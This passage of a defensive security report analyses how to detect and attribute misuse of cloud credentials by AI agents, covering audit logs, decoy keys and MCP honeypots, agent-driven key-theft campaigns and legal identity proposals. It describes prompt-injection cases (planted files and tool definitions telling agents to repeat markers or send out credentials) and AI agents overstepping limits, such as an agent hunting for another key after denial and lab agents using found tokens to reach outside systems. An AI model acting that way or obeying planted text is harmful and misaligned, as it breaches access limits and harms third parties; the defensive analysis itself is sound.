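| *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, tuned rules | OpenAgentSafety | 72.8% | 5.9% of safe runs | Yes |

The last column matters most for a company that already uses agents. Canale's harmless activity included backups, new software and emergency repairs but no AI agents, so his false-alarm figures may be too low for such a company. False-positive rates were much higher in the test with safe agent runs. At those rates, a company with 2,000 legitimate runs a day would get about 236 false alerts from the full audit and 118 from the tuned version.

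Other results vary widely. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports that an earlier detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic records, wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data. It also reports that *TraceAegis*, a 2025 system, scored above 0.94 on F1, which combines precision and detection rate, but needed labelled examples for each scenario. An F1 score depends on how common attacks are in the test data, so it does not show how a detector would perform where attacks are rare.

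*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined how eleven works tested such detectors. Three didn't test whether performance held up when the data changed, and eight did so only to a limited extent. None fully tested a detector on a different benchmark. The paper's search was not systematic and may have missed some work. Even so, a company would be wise to test any of these detectors on its own agents before relying on a published figure.

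### What the provider and the operator can see

The provider receives requests and the operator holds the instructions that led to them. Their evidence differs for each of the three cases.

| Case | In the provider's log | In the operator's records |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's agent uses a stolen credential | Possibly a new address, new actions or a burst | No agent run that matches the requests |
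| The company's agent exceeds its task | A permitted action, perhaps on an unfamiliar resource | The assigned task and the step where the agent departed from it |
| Hostile input redirects the agent | The same as for a mistake | The planted text and the actions that followed it |

A provider has an advantage because it can compare the same application across thousands of customers. AWS and Microsoft sell detection services that score an identity's activity against its history. *Graph Neural Network Based Adaptive Threat Detection* (2025) notes that these systems are closed, which makes them hard to interpret or extend. A customer may not be able to find out how the service treats an agent whose behaviour changes every week.

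When run 13 deletes invoices-archive, the provider's best clue is that the role has never touched this bucket before. The operator can see that Maria asked for test storage to be cleared and that the bucket's name came from a file, so it can compare the action with the task. This tests for misuse more directly than comparing the action with last month's activity.

An operator can't always see everything an agent was told, particularly if it bought the agent from someone else. *TraceAegis* (2025) is designed for this situation and uses only the tool calls that pass through a gateway, with their inputs, outputs and order. It could detect that the agent deleted a bucket without the usual check, but without the agent's prompts it could not determine whether Maria had asked for that.

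Methods that rely on the agent's own records also have limits. *AgentSpy* (2026) observes that they depend on the agent's cooperation and the completeness of those records, and that their smallest unit is a single action. If an agent writes a script and runs it, its record may contain one step while the cloud provider's log contains 300 requests. The operator therefore needs the provider's log to learn what the script did, and that log must include a run identifier so the operator can match the requests to the agent's record.

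### Eight minutes from infection to login

Elastic studied 27 confirmed cases of infostealers, malicious programs that collect passwords and browser sessions. Attackers logged in with the stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after infection. The sample is small and some attackers were faster than the average, but the figure gives some idea of how quickly a defender has to act.

Those eight minutes end when the attacker first uses the credential, so cloud logs can't help before then. Only detection on the infected computer could prompt the company to revoke the credential before it is used. After the login, the time left to detect the attacker from cloud behaviour depends on how fast the attacker moves. In the five-minute case, the defender had less than five minutes, because the agent spent part of that time finding the secret.

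In Canale's simulation, acting automatically on the language model's verdict contained 17 attacks, in a median of 8.9 minutes. Having a person review every alert contained 32, but the median rose to 28.7 minutes and staff had to do 76 reviews a day instead of 6. Both medians would have been too slow to stop the five-minute theft. The model took only about one to six seconds per alert.

An alert can arrive in seconds, but deciding to take a production system offline takes an hour, according to Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems, quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advises organisations to improve their detection of high-volume bursts, collect their logs in one place and practise their response plans. Practice is probably the cheapest way to speed up the decision to take a system offline.

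A company can also decide in advance which identities software may suspend without human approval. In Canale's simulation, two of the 16 automatic actions each day affected legitimate activity. At that rate, suspending one session of StorageCleanup is easy to justify, because a mistake would delay one night's cleanup. Suspending ArchiveIndexer would stop all twenty agent runs, and suspending the payroll system could leave staff unpaid, so those decisions need a person who is available at 02:17.

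## Decoy credentials and decoy services

Behavioural detectors have to find misuse among a much larger amount of legitimate activity. A honeytoken, or decoy credential, avoids most of that problem because it has no legitimate use. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on decoys on 16 September 2026. Its reason, quoted in TechRadar's *CISA urges business to deploy decoys, lures, and honeypots to catch hackers*, is that many organisations struggle to detect intruders who use legitimate credentials and the tools already on a system. CISA also counts fake records and files as honeytokens. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure to Plant Decoys Inside Networks* reports that CISA rates honeytokens as less complex than honeypots, which are whole decoy systems with deliberate weaknesses.

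### Planting a decoy key

The company with the cleanup agent could make a honeytoken from an ordinary AWS access key. It would create a user with a plausible name, such as billing-export, in a separate AWS account that holds nothing of value, give the user no permissions, and issue a key. Because the key is genuine, AWS would authenticate anyone who presents it, but it would then refuse almost everything they ask for. In the access formula, Valid(c) is true and Permitted(p, a, x) is false.

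An engineer then leaves the key where an intruder would look, for example in a settings file in the cleanup agent's container. The agent gets its real credentials from the broker and has no reason to open that file. CloudTrail logs refused requests as well as successful ones, so the company can set an alert for any record that contains the decoy key's identifier. The company should test the alert by using the key once.

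To learn where a thief found the key, the company makes a different one for each place and keeps a register:

| Decoy key | Where the company put it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| AKIAEXAMPLE01 | Settings file in run 13's container | Run 13 and the container's administrators |
| AKIAEXAMPLE02 | Google's secret store, next to ArchiveIndexer's secret | archive-sync and three engineers |
| AKIAEXAMPLE03 | A private code repository | 40 developers and the build system |

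Suppose planted text leads run 13 to send its settings to a stranger, who tries the decoy key AKIAEXAMPLE01 a week later. The request might come from a permitted network, use common client software and ask only for a list of buckets. A behavioural detector would have little evidence of misuse, but the register shows that the key was placed in run 13's container. The thief has also carried an identifier from one system to another, which helps link providers' logs that otherwise have no value in common. If the company replaces the decoy every night, the key also shows which night it was stolen.

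A decoy resource might expose a thief who uses only StorageCleanup's real credential, which a decoy key cannot do. Microsoft offers a version for Azure that adds decoy objects to existing workloads. In AWS, the company could create a bucket named payroll-exports and let StorageCleanup read it. The agent lists every bucket and checks its tags each night, so the alert should trigger only when somebody opens a file inside. To detect that, the company has to turn on CloudTrail's logging of file reads. A decoy can also be an account. Microsoft's *Deceptive Defense* describes dormant accounts that raise an alert when anyone tries to sign in.

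### The decoy calculation

The provider with 1,000,000 sessions a day, 10 of them malicious, got about 1,000 false alerts from a behavioural detector that caught 99% of attacks. Suppose that 30% of malicious sessions touch a decoy, and one in ten million benign sessions does so by accident:

True alerts: 0.3 × 10 = 3

False alerts: 999,990 ÷ 10,000,000 ≈ 0.1

Precision: 3 / (3 + 0.1) ≈ 97%

If each alert takes ten minutes, the decoy requires about half an hour of staff time a day, compared with roughly 21 full shifts for the behavioural detector. But the decoy misses seven of the ten malicious sessions, while the behavioural detector misses almost none.

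The decoy is more precise because it separates malicious from benign sessions by a larger ratio. A malicious session is 990 times as likely as a benign one to trigger the behavioural detector (99% against 0.1%), and three million times as likely to touch the decoy. Before any alert, the odds that a session is malicious are about 1 to 100,000. An alert multiplies those odds by the detector's ratio, which gives about 1 to 100 for the behavioural detector and 30 to 1 for the decoy.

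The result depends heavily on how rarely legitimate software touches the decoy:

| Malicious sessions that touch it | Benign sessions that touch it | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 in 10 million | 3 | 0.1 | 97% |
| 30% | 1 in 1 million | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 30% | 1 in 100,000 | 3 | 10 | 23% |
| 3% | 1 in 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | 75% |

Thirty million benign sessions without a false alert would support the assumed false-alert rate of one in ten million with 95% confidence. The provider could collect that many in a month, but a company with 2,000 agent runs a day would need about 41 years. So the company has to estimate the rate from what its software is supposed to read, and correct the estimate when false alerts arrive.

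### What attackers' agents sent to Amazon's decoys

Amazon runs MadPot, a network of honeypots with tens of thousands of sensors that imitate commonly attacked software. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) reports that the sensors log almost two billion interactions with attackers a day. In an earlier case, Amazon learned from a decoy that Sandworm, a group tied to Russia, was also targeting one of its customers, and warned the customer in time.

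Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a more unusual campaign that reached the decoys. It began on 3 October 2026, and Amazon says it disrupted the campaign on 5 November. The attackers' agents ran on ARTEX and searched the internet for exposed AI applications that held API keys for language models. They extracted the keys, checked that they worked and added them to a shared pool, which paid for the model use in the next round of searching.

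Some of Amazon's decoys imitated services that give programs access to language models. The agents sent them requests containing the agents' own operating memory, including records of their campaigns. The design of ARTEX probably explains why. @IT reports that the framework can switch automatically to another model provider or key when one runs out of quota. If a decoy had been among those providers, ARTEX would have sent it the same kind of requests it sends to a real model. Those requests would have included instructions and earlier findings, because a model keeps nothing between requests and the software around it has to send that information again each time.

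The captured records therefore included the task and instructions behind the activity, which a cloud provider's audit log lacks. Operators had told the agents to work through countries in a fixed order, to prefer companies' production sites over personal projects, and to grade each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it could reach. They had also required the agents to send all outgoing traffic through proxies, so the network origin in a victim's log would probably be a proxy. In a separate campaign, the attackers used live deepfakes to try to pass identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

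The records listed hundreds of targets, but Amazon says attackers did not necessarily breach all of them. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* adds that Amazon could not independently verify every outcome the agents recorded. An agent that recorded obtaining a working key may have misread a reply or collected another defender's decoy. Amazon notified customers who might have been affected and published its findings so that others could investigate. An organisation listed in the records needs its own logs to establish whether anyone got in.

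The two news accounts also differ. Columbus Post reports that the agents contacted the decoys until mid-November, so 5 November may be when only the main campaign ended. It also reports that Amazon had "moderate confidence" that the attackers used ARTEX, whereas Cybernews treats the use of ARTEX as established and applies the phrase to the attackers' links to China.

### An agent inside a decoy tool server

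In a wider study of its decoys, presented on 3 December, AWS found that the median time between switching on a new AI decoy and the first attack on it had fallen from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. The fastest attack came after 87 seconds, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026). A decoy on the internet will therefore soon receive connections, though most may come from scanning programs.

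One visitor to the decoy, an imitation MCP server with tools for obtaining cloud credentials and running commands, behaved differently. It asked for the list of tools, used the right one to take decoy credentials within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions, and tested the credentials within ten seconds. It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. It mapped storage buckets and user accounts, asked for a key to Bedrock (AWS's service for language models), and tried five ways of extracting synthetic data, changing its method after each failure.

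AWS concluded with moderate confidence that this was an autonomous agent. According to Computertrends, AWS reasoned that a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and would probably have mistyped something, while a fixed script could have matched the speed but could not have called tools it was not written to use. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) notes that the tools had no public documentation, which strengthens the case against a script. The timing also fits an agent, since about a quarter of the actions followed the previous one within half a second, and the longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the intruder changed strategy. The 348 milliseconds are harder to interpret because that is quick even for a language model, so ordinary code may have picked out the tool by searching for a word such as "credentials".

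Speed alone is poor evidence of an agent. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes six rented machines that took 53 decoy AWS credentials from a set of honeypots over six days. Somebody tried each credential on Bedrock's cheapest model within ten seconds of its theft. A simple script would produce the same action 53 times. In both cases the intruders took only seconds to test what they stole, so an alert on a decoy key could follow soon after the theft, but only once the audit log delivers the record of that test.

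### How reliably agents take the bait

A briefing by the Cloud Security Alliance, SANS and RSAC says that agents "cannot easily tell valid credentials or systems from honeypots" (quoted by Acalvio, 2026, which sells decoys). The July intrusion at Hugging Face gives the claim some support. OpenAI's agents used 14 user tokens they had found in a public dataset, and would probably have tried a decoy token left among them.

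The security company Sysdig tested a different kind of bait in a field experiment. While investigating attacks on a flaw in marimo, a programming tool, its researchers put a file in a vulnerable container, containing an instruction for any language model reading it to repeat a hidden marker. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told Infosecurity Magazine that every AI-driven operator the team tracked repeated the marker. A human attacker opened the file twice, recognised the bait and avoided it. Unlike a honeytoken, such a marker separates agents from people. But the result is hard to judge without the number of operators, and it would be circular if the researchers had used the marker to decide which operators were AI-driven. Morin's explanation that AI "can't help but follow instructions" is also too strong, because developers train models to resist planted text and an attacker can filter it out.

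GitGuardian's test with a simulated repository was closer to a controlled study, because the researchers chose the agent and knew where every credential was. But the model declined to use the credentials the agent found, so honeytokens in that repository would have raised no alert. The share of agents that find a decoy is therefore an upper limit on the share that trigger it, and a test has to measure both. The 30% in the calculation is an assumption, and none of these studies provides a figure to replace it.

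Microsoft was using decoys before AI agents began attacking cloud accounts. TechNewsWorld reported in 2024 that Microsoft monitored about 25,000 phishing sites a day and entered decoy credentials into about 20% of them. The credentials led to fake tenants where Microsoft logged everything an attacker did.

Microsoft's analysis of ARTEX in November 2026 recommends honeypots, honeytokens, deliberately slow replies and "fake wins", false signs of success that persuade an agent to stop. @IT reports that Microsoft found these measures reduced attack traffic and detected attacks with high precision, but gives no figures for either effect. The claim about precision agrees with the calculation. The fall in traffic is harder to interpret, because agents that stop attacking a decoy may have given up or moved to a real system. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups* describes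 the aim as diverting autonomous attacks from legitimate infrastructure, so a drop in requests to that infrastructure would be a better measure of success.

### Misuse that never touches a decoy

An outsider who steals StorageCleanup's credential, deletes the buckets it can reach and leaves has no need for a second credential, so would probably never touch a decoy one. If the company's own agent mistakes invoices-archive for test storage, it uses its proper credential on a real bucket, and decoys nearby record nothing. Storm-3168's second service principal also already had the roles it needed to delete storage accounts, although decoy accounts among the real ones might have raised an alert early in the seven-minute burst.

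Whether a decoy credential exposes a hijacked agent depends on the planted instructions. In August 2026, somebody tried to load false tool definitions into one of AWS's decoy MCP servers. The definitions included instructions for connecting agents to send credentials to an outside server. AWS found no agent that had used them. If an agent had followed them and sent a honeytoken from its settings, the alert would have come when the recipient tried the key. An instruction to delete a folder would have produced no alert.

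A decoy can also go unused for weeks, or attract little activity at first. In 2024 the security company Permiso deliberately leaked an AWS key on GitHub. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that the first attempts to use the key came within minutes, but heavy use began only about 40 days later, with more than 75,000 prompts in two days. Permiso had logged the prompts, which showed that somebody was running a role-play chatbot at its expense. If Permiso had disabled the key at the first alert, as a company normally should, it would not have learned what the key was being used for. It could wait because it had built the environment as a trap.

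### Alerts from the company's own agents

The calculation assumes that legitimate software has almost no reason to touch a decoy, but some legitimate agents have one. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find leaked secrets in the company's repositories and check which still work. The agent finds the decoy key AKIAEXAMPLE03 and tests it, as instructed. Five such sessions a day would add five false alerts and cut the provider's precision from 97% to 37%.

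To keep approved scans from setting off decoys, the company can let the scanner report keys without testing them and have a separate service, which holds the register of decoys, do the testing. This is safer than ignoring alerts from approved scans, which would let an intruder who hijacked the scanning agent pass unnoticed. It is also safer than giving the scanner a list of decoys to skip, because the list would be valuable to anyone who stole it. People can trip decoys too, and Microsoft suggests telling some staff about them in advance, though anyone who knows about a decoy could avoid it or give it away.

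Some alerts from a company's own agents deserve attention even when no attacker is involved. For example, a cleanup agent has exceeded its task if it is denied access, searches its container for another key and tries the decoy it finds.

Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, proposes a credential broker that plants decoys next to each agent's working credentials. If anyone uses a decoy, the broker revokes all of that agent's credentials, alerts the security team and quarantines the agent's sessions. The design is an early draft without test results. Hartman calls the use of a decoy an "unambiguous indicator of compromise", but the scanning agent is a counterexample. Automatic revocation also lets anyone who can put text where an agent will read it stop the agent's work by telling it to try the decoy. That risk is acceptable for one cleanup run, but less so for an agent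 that processes payments.

Decoys also need upkeep. An intruder may ignore a key in a file that nobody has updated for three years, and an out-of-date register will point to the wrong place. Zeltser writes in *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?* that companies have long treated decoys as optional, partly because of the hours they take. He recommends adding them to projects that already have a security team's attention. His examples in *Articles on Deception* include a false MCP server entry in an agent's configuration, which takes little effort to add and reveals an intruder who follows it.

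### From the place of theft to a suspect

An alert on AKIAEXAMPLE03 shows that the key came from the private repository. Forty developers and the build system could read it, and any of them might have leaked it, through a stolen laptop or a hijacked coding agent. The repository's access log may reduce the number of possible sources if it records who copied the files. An alert on a decoy left in a public place doesn't help identify the source, because anyone could have taken the decoy.

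Whoever uses the key may not have taken it, either. Thieves sell credentials and leave them where others find them, and the agents in Amazon's records pooled theirs. The address on the request may belong to a proxy, which those agents were instructed to use. The company can still act on the alert by closing the leak in the repository and replacing the real secrets stored beside the decoy, since whoever copied the decoy probably copied them too.

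## From an account to the model and the people behind it

After a theft, the victim's log may contain only an account and the address of a proxy. To identify a person, an investigator has to find out which agent run sent the request, which model directed the run, whose account was used to access the model and who was using that account. The records that show this usually belong to different organisations.

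### Who holds the evidence

Suppose an outsider's agent on a rented server used a stolen StorageCleanup credential to delete invoices-archive at 02:17:08. AWS has the audit record of the request, but the record of the agent run is on the rented server, with the harness. Cisco Talos, a security research group, explains that tools such as Claude Code and Cursor leave prompt logs on the machines they run on. Such a log could contain the operator's instruction, the model's name and the deletion.

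The investigator normally needs help from the hosting company or the police to get access to that server, unless its operator has left it open. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*, CrowdStrike found prompts, session histories and ARTEX settings that the attacker behind a series of attacks on South Korean financial institutions had left in public directories. The attacker ran ARTEX mainly on a DeepSeek model and also used Claude Code and Grok. The files had been open since mid-August, about seven weeks before CrowdStrike published its findings. Such mistakes are uncommon. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 1,465 exposed ARTEX consoles but only 32 open directories on those machines.

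The model provider may have kept the agent's prompts and the model's replies. If the model wrote the deletion command, its reply probably contained the name "invoices-archive" shortly before 02:17:08. An investigator could give the provider that name and time, and the provider could search for the account that received the reply. The provider may also have the account's payment details and sign-in addresses, but it would probably want a legal order before handing them over. The search would find nothing if the customer has an agreement under which the provider keeps no prompts.

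A model provider can also link attacks on different victims. In August 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, described a criminal who had used Claude Code for data extortion against potentially 17 or more organisations in a month. Each victim could see only its own intrusion. In a later analysis of 13,873 observations of malicious activity, Anthropic found that an espionage campaign from November 2025 used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers do. The campaign stood out because an AI agent organised the attack, which a list of techniques compiled from a victim's logs would not have shown.

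| Link | Main evidence | Who holds it | What can break the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to credential | Audit log | Cloud provider | Missing or expired records |
| Credential to agent run | Prompt log and record of tool calls | The agent's operator | The operator deletes or withholds them |
| Agent run to model | Harness settings, log of model requests | The agent's operator and the model provider | Several models in one run, or a self-hosted model |
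| Model to account | API key, payment details, sign-in addresses | Model provider | A stolen or resold key |
| Account to person | Identity, payment and device records | Model provider, bank, hosting company | A false identity or a shared account |

One run may involve several model providers. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that a group CrowdStrike calls VAPOR PANDA used DeepSeek and a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. In one intrusion, the planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes. The companies that supplied the models may have had a very detailed record of the attack, but an investigator who cannot name the second model does not know which company to ask.

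### When the attacker hosts the model

If an attacker runs a model on their own machines, there is no model provider account to trace. Identifying the model doesn't settle whether such an account exists. DeepSeek, for example, sells access to its models but also publishes models that anyone can download, and it has no record of what a downloaded copy does.

The computer that runs the model still has an owner, but the owner may be a victim of the attacker. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* summarises Google's finding that UNC6508, a group linked to China, hosted a local model in compromised cloud environments during a campaign against US medical facilities. In another case in April 2026, an attacker used hijacked cloud accounts to start powerful graphics processors for AI work at the victims' expense. The cloud provider's records would show which principal started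 the machines and when, but that principal would belong to a victim. To trace the attacker further, the investigator would have to work out how the attacker entered that victim's account, starting again from the first row of the table.

When a model is self-hosted, more of the evidence is also on the machine that runs it. If an investigator copies the machine's disk before the attacker deletes it, the prompt log may be as informative as any records a model provider could have supplied. A cloud customer who finds an unfamiliar model on its servers should therefore save a copy of the machine before shutting it down.

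### Stolen keys that identify the wrong customer

A model provider's log can lead investigators to an innocent customer. Biometric Update reports Google's warning that when someone uses a stolen API key, the legitimate account holder is charged for the activity and it is attributed to them. Google also found an exposed server with more than 23,800 harvested secrets, including keys for AI services, and saw the average advertised price of an AI account more than double during 2026.

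An attacker who stole METR's key in March 2026 used models for three weeks. That use was worth about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day. According to METR (2026), a researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server behind a sign-in page. A fault in the application silently switched the sign-in off and exposed the server to the internet for several days.

METR didn't notice at first because it often runs large evaluations, which look similar, and its staff were used to strange error messages about usage limits. Its dashboard did not show all users the requests that exceeded those limits. The model developer had given METR free credits, so no bill arrived. METR also had no way to cap spending on the key.

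Throughout those weeks, the provider's records would have attributed the requests to METR. If the attacker had used the models to break into a company, an investigator who traced the attack to the model account would have found METR, an AI safety organisation. METR could have cleared itself by showing that no evaluation matched the usage, which is how it eventually recognised the theft. It then traced the key to the researcher's server, replaced the credentials there and alerted the AI company. It has since added spending alerts where it can. These would shorten a similar theft, though an attacker who kept spending low could stay below the threshold.

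Whoever uses a stolen key may have bought it rather than stolen it. ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that analyses attacks on decoys, lists three likely reasons for stealing AI keys: to resell them, to use the models without paying, and to find out what else they can access. A thief who tests a key and sells it leaves one small request in the provider's log, while the buyer leaves thousands. Finding the buyer would explain the intrusion but not the theft.

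Pooling keys, as the agents in Amazon's records did, spreads the evidence across more accounts. If an operator divided VAPOR PANDA's 1.4 billion tokens equally among 20 stolen keys, each account would belong to a victim and show only 70 million tokens. If those accounts were with several model providers, no provider would see the whole intrusion.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has warned that static API keys and long-lived bearer tokens do not prove who is presenting them, Biometric Update reports. Sender-constrained tokens would help model providers for the same reason they help cloud services. Until providers require them, investigators can use the name on a model account to find someone to question, but that person may be another victim.

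### A shared tool is weak evidence of its user

ARTEX left recognisable traces in several intrusions, including the ConnectWise attack, but they do little to identify the attacker. The tool's developer withdrew the original code on 8 October 2026, but copies still circulate. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* mentions a localised version called ScopeWeaver and a commercial one, ARTEX PRO. It also reports that about 650 of the 1,465 exposed consoles Censys counted were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, which leaves roughly 815 that look distinct. Neither figure is a count of users, because one operator may run several consoles and others keep theirs off the public internet.

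TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* reports that unnamed attackers ran another version, AntiFox, on Alibaba Cloud to attack AWS customers, in some cases entering their accounts with valid credentials. An investigator would learn more from Alibaba's record of who rented the servers than from recognising the software.

The value of a match depends on how much more often one suspect uses the tool than another. For two suspects, A and B:

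odds after the match = odds before × (how often A uses ARTEX ÷ how often B uses it)

If investigators consider suspects A and B equally likely, and A uses ARTEX in 80% of its intrusions and B in 40%, a match to ARTEX makes A twice as likely as B, or 67% likely if there are no other suspects. If both use it equally often, the match doesn't change the odds between them. Help Net Security reports that by November 2026 Microsoft had seen at least six groups using ARTEX, some tied to China and some to North Korea. Microsoft describes the users as a mix of state-sponsored and financially motivated groups.

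Knowing which model ARTEX uses does little to identify the operator, who can choose any model and switch between providers. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* quotes an FBI alert of 13 November that found DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common choice. The FBI attributes this to their capabilities, low price and lack of visible safeguards when the user describes the work as penetration testing. Those advantages would appeal to an attacker in any country.

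### What Amazon's "moderate confidence" rested on

Amazon attributed the campaigns its decoys had recorded to several separate groups linked to China, "with moderate confidence". (The Vanguard USA agrees with Cybernews that the phrase referred to the link with China, not to the use of ARTEX.) According to Cybernews, Amazon gave four reasons:

| Amazon's reason | Why it helps | Other explanations |
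|---|---|---|
| Prompts in simplified Chinese | Operators usually write in a language they know well | Chinese speakers live in many countries, and some prompts may have come with the tool |
| Settings for China's time zone | They suggest where the operator works | A copied configuration, or a deliberate choice |
| Targets consistent with Chinese interests | They suggest a motive | Criminals may choose the same targets for money |
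| Tools used mainly by groups linked to China | They fit the other evidence | Other groups can download the tools |

Together these reasons are more persuasive than the tool alone. The operators also had no obvious reason to expect that anyone would read their agents' memory, so they are less likely to have planted a false trail. But the reasons overlap, because one Chinese-speaking criminal working from China could account for the language, the time zone and the choice of tool. An investigator should therefore not multiply their weights as if they were independent.

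They are also much better evidence of a link to China than of direction by its government. Some instructions told the agents to avoid government domains and targets in mainland China. A state group might exclude mainland China, but so might a criminal who wanted to avoid the local police. If the exclusion of government domains covered foreign governments too, it would fit theft for profit better than espionage. CrowdStrike made a similar distinction in the South Korean case, which it thought was probably the work of an individual in China, not a confirmed state group.

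Amazon reached the same level of confidence about attacks on East Asian universities in September 2026, which used a different set of AI agents called Cairn. Amazon had found the attackers' server open on the internet, with its prompts and settings, and could reconstruct the campaign in detail, but its evidence for who was behind the agents was still indirect. IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* says Amazon relied on simplified Chinese prompts, timestamps in China's time zone and the choice of universities.

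A finding can seem stronger than it is when many organisations repeat it. Cybernews notes that the FBI's alert summarises 11 earlier reports and describes no new incidents. The alert is a useful collection of warnings, but it does not independently confirm any of the attributions.

### When the operator is a known laboratory

Attribution should be easier when an AI laboratory runs both the model and the agent, because it can read the logs without anyone's permission. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had its agents' transcripts but still didn't connect the agents to the breach until nine days after it happened.

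Another case took much longer. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least 44 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. If the affected system kept logs for 30 days, the relevant records would have been deleted before OpenAI learned of the access. With 90 days of logs, Australian investigators would have had six days to save them.

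The delay had two parts with different remedies. Between June and August, OpenAI needed a way to notice that a run had reached another organisation's system, such as by searching its transcripts for outside addresses. Between August and 10 September, OpenAI already knew that this had happened. A laboratory may reasonably spend some of that time checking what its agent did, but it can first send a brief warning so that the other organisation preserves its logs.

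Outside reviewers may not fill the gap. METR says that OpenAI limited its investigation of the Hugging Face attack to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That period is longer than the one week The Indian Express reported, but it still began eight days after the agent reached the Medicare files.

### Identifiers that lead to a responsible party

Several proposals would make agents carry an identifier that leads to someone accountable. In the framework from Ramil and colleagues, the responsible person signs a delegation that has a time limit and is backed by collateral pledged in advance. The signature is meant to stop an owner from later denying any connection with the agent, and the collateral funds compensation if the agent does harm.

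*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a legal structure called the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The law would treat any action carrying the A-corp's digital credential as the A-corp's own, whichever model or copy of an agent took it.

If the company with the cleanup agent formed an A-corp, it would disclose itself as the owner, and a public registry would store the A-corp's public keys. The main agent would hold the private key and give run 13 a limited token, such as one that allowed it to delete test buckets until 03:00. The storage service would check the token's signature and limits before acting. After a disputed deletion, an investigator could trace the token through each delegation to the A-corp and then to its owner.

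Arbel and colleagues call this link to a human "thin" identity. "Thick" identity means telling AI agents apart as separate actors with stable goals, which is difficult when agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear within minutes. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to solve this indirectly. Agents need money and computing power to achieve anything, so those in charge of an A-corp would share control only with agents that have the same goals, and an A-corp that chose badly would run out of resources. This works only if agents recognise threats to their resources and respond sensibly. Planted text could make an agent spend the A-corp's money on a stranger's behalf long before competition removed the A-corp from the market.

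The registry does not exist. Arbel and colleagues argue that the technology is already in wide use, and cite laws in Wyoming and Tennessee that recognise organisations governed by software. They doubt that enough people would register voluntarily. Someone injured by an agent had no chance to choose a registered one, and some businesses prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. They would therefore eventually require agents to register and businesses to check that they have. Penalties for a business that fails to check could include joint liability.

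### Objections to compulsory identifiers

A stolen A-corp key would cause the same problem as METR's stolen API key, and would also have legal consequences. If every action taken with the key counts as the A-corp's own, the owner's stake could pay for a thief's conduct. Arbel and colleagues expect this risk to make A-corps guard their keys carefully. Tokens with narrow permissions would probably help more. Arbel and colleagues give the example of a token that authorises purchases of up to $100, and a similar limit would have ended the misuse of METR's key almost immediately. The law could also make an exception for thefts that the owner reports promptly, but courts would then have to decide which thefts were genuine.

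Attackers' agents would carry no identifier. Under the proposal, businesses would respond by refusing to deal with unregistered agents. That could work for a bank opening an account, but it would work much less well for a cloud service, which cannot reliably tell an agent from an ordinary script. To catch an attacker's agent, the service would have to require registration from all software, including payroll systems. Compulsory identifiers would therefore help most with companies' own agents, since companies have less reason to hide them.

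Privacy depends on who can read the registry. Arbel and colleagues compare the credential to a payment card. The shop learns that the card is valid, while the bank withholds the customer's name unless a legal order requires disclosure. But they also want A-corps to disclose their owners and publicly record changes of ownership. If the registry were fully public, any shop could look up the owner. A permanent number would also let businesses combine their records of everything a person's agents do. The registry could issue a different number for each business and keep the links between the numbers secret, but that would make the registry a valuable target.

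Registration and the capital behind it cost money. Arbel and colleagues see this as an advantage because it discourages people from creating a new A-corp for every agent. A large company would hardly notice the expense, but a volunteer who runs an agent to maintain free software might stop. Placing the duty to register on whoever runs an agent, rather than whoever publishes the code, would spare most open-source developers. Arbel and colleagues also describe a lighter version covering only high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, which seems a better place to start. Requiring developers to build identifiers into their code would achieve little, since anyone with a copy could remove them, and copies of ARTEX remained after the original was gone.

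### Finding the source and assigning responsibility

Technical attribution establishes which account, run and model produced an action. Legal responsibility also depends on what people knew, what they could have prevented and what duties they had. Arbel and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a household assistant whose owner agrees to let it improve the internet connection. Its sub-agents then use default credentials to connect to neighbouring networks, including a defence contractor's. With a perfect log, investigators could trace the connections to the owner, who approved the task without knowing how the agents would do it. Arbel and colleagues argue that punishing someone who could not practicably have prevented the harm would deter nobody.

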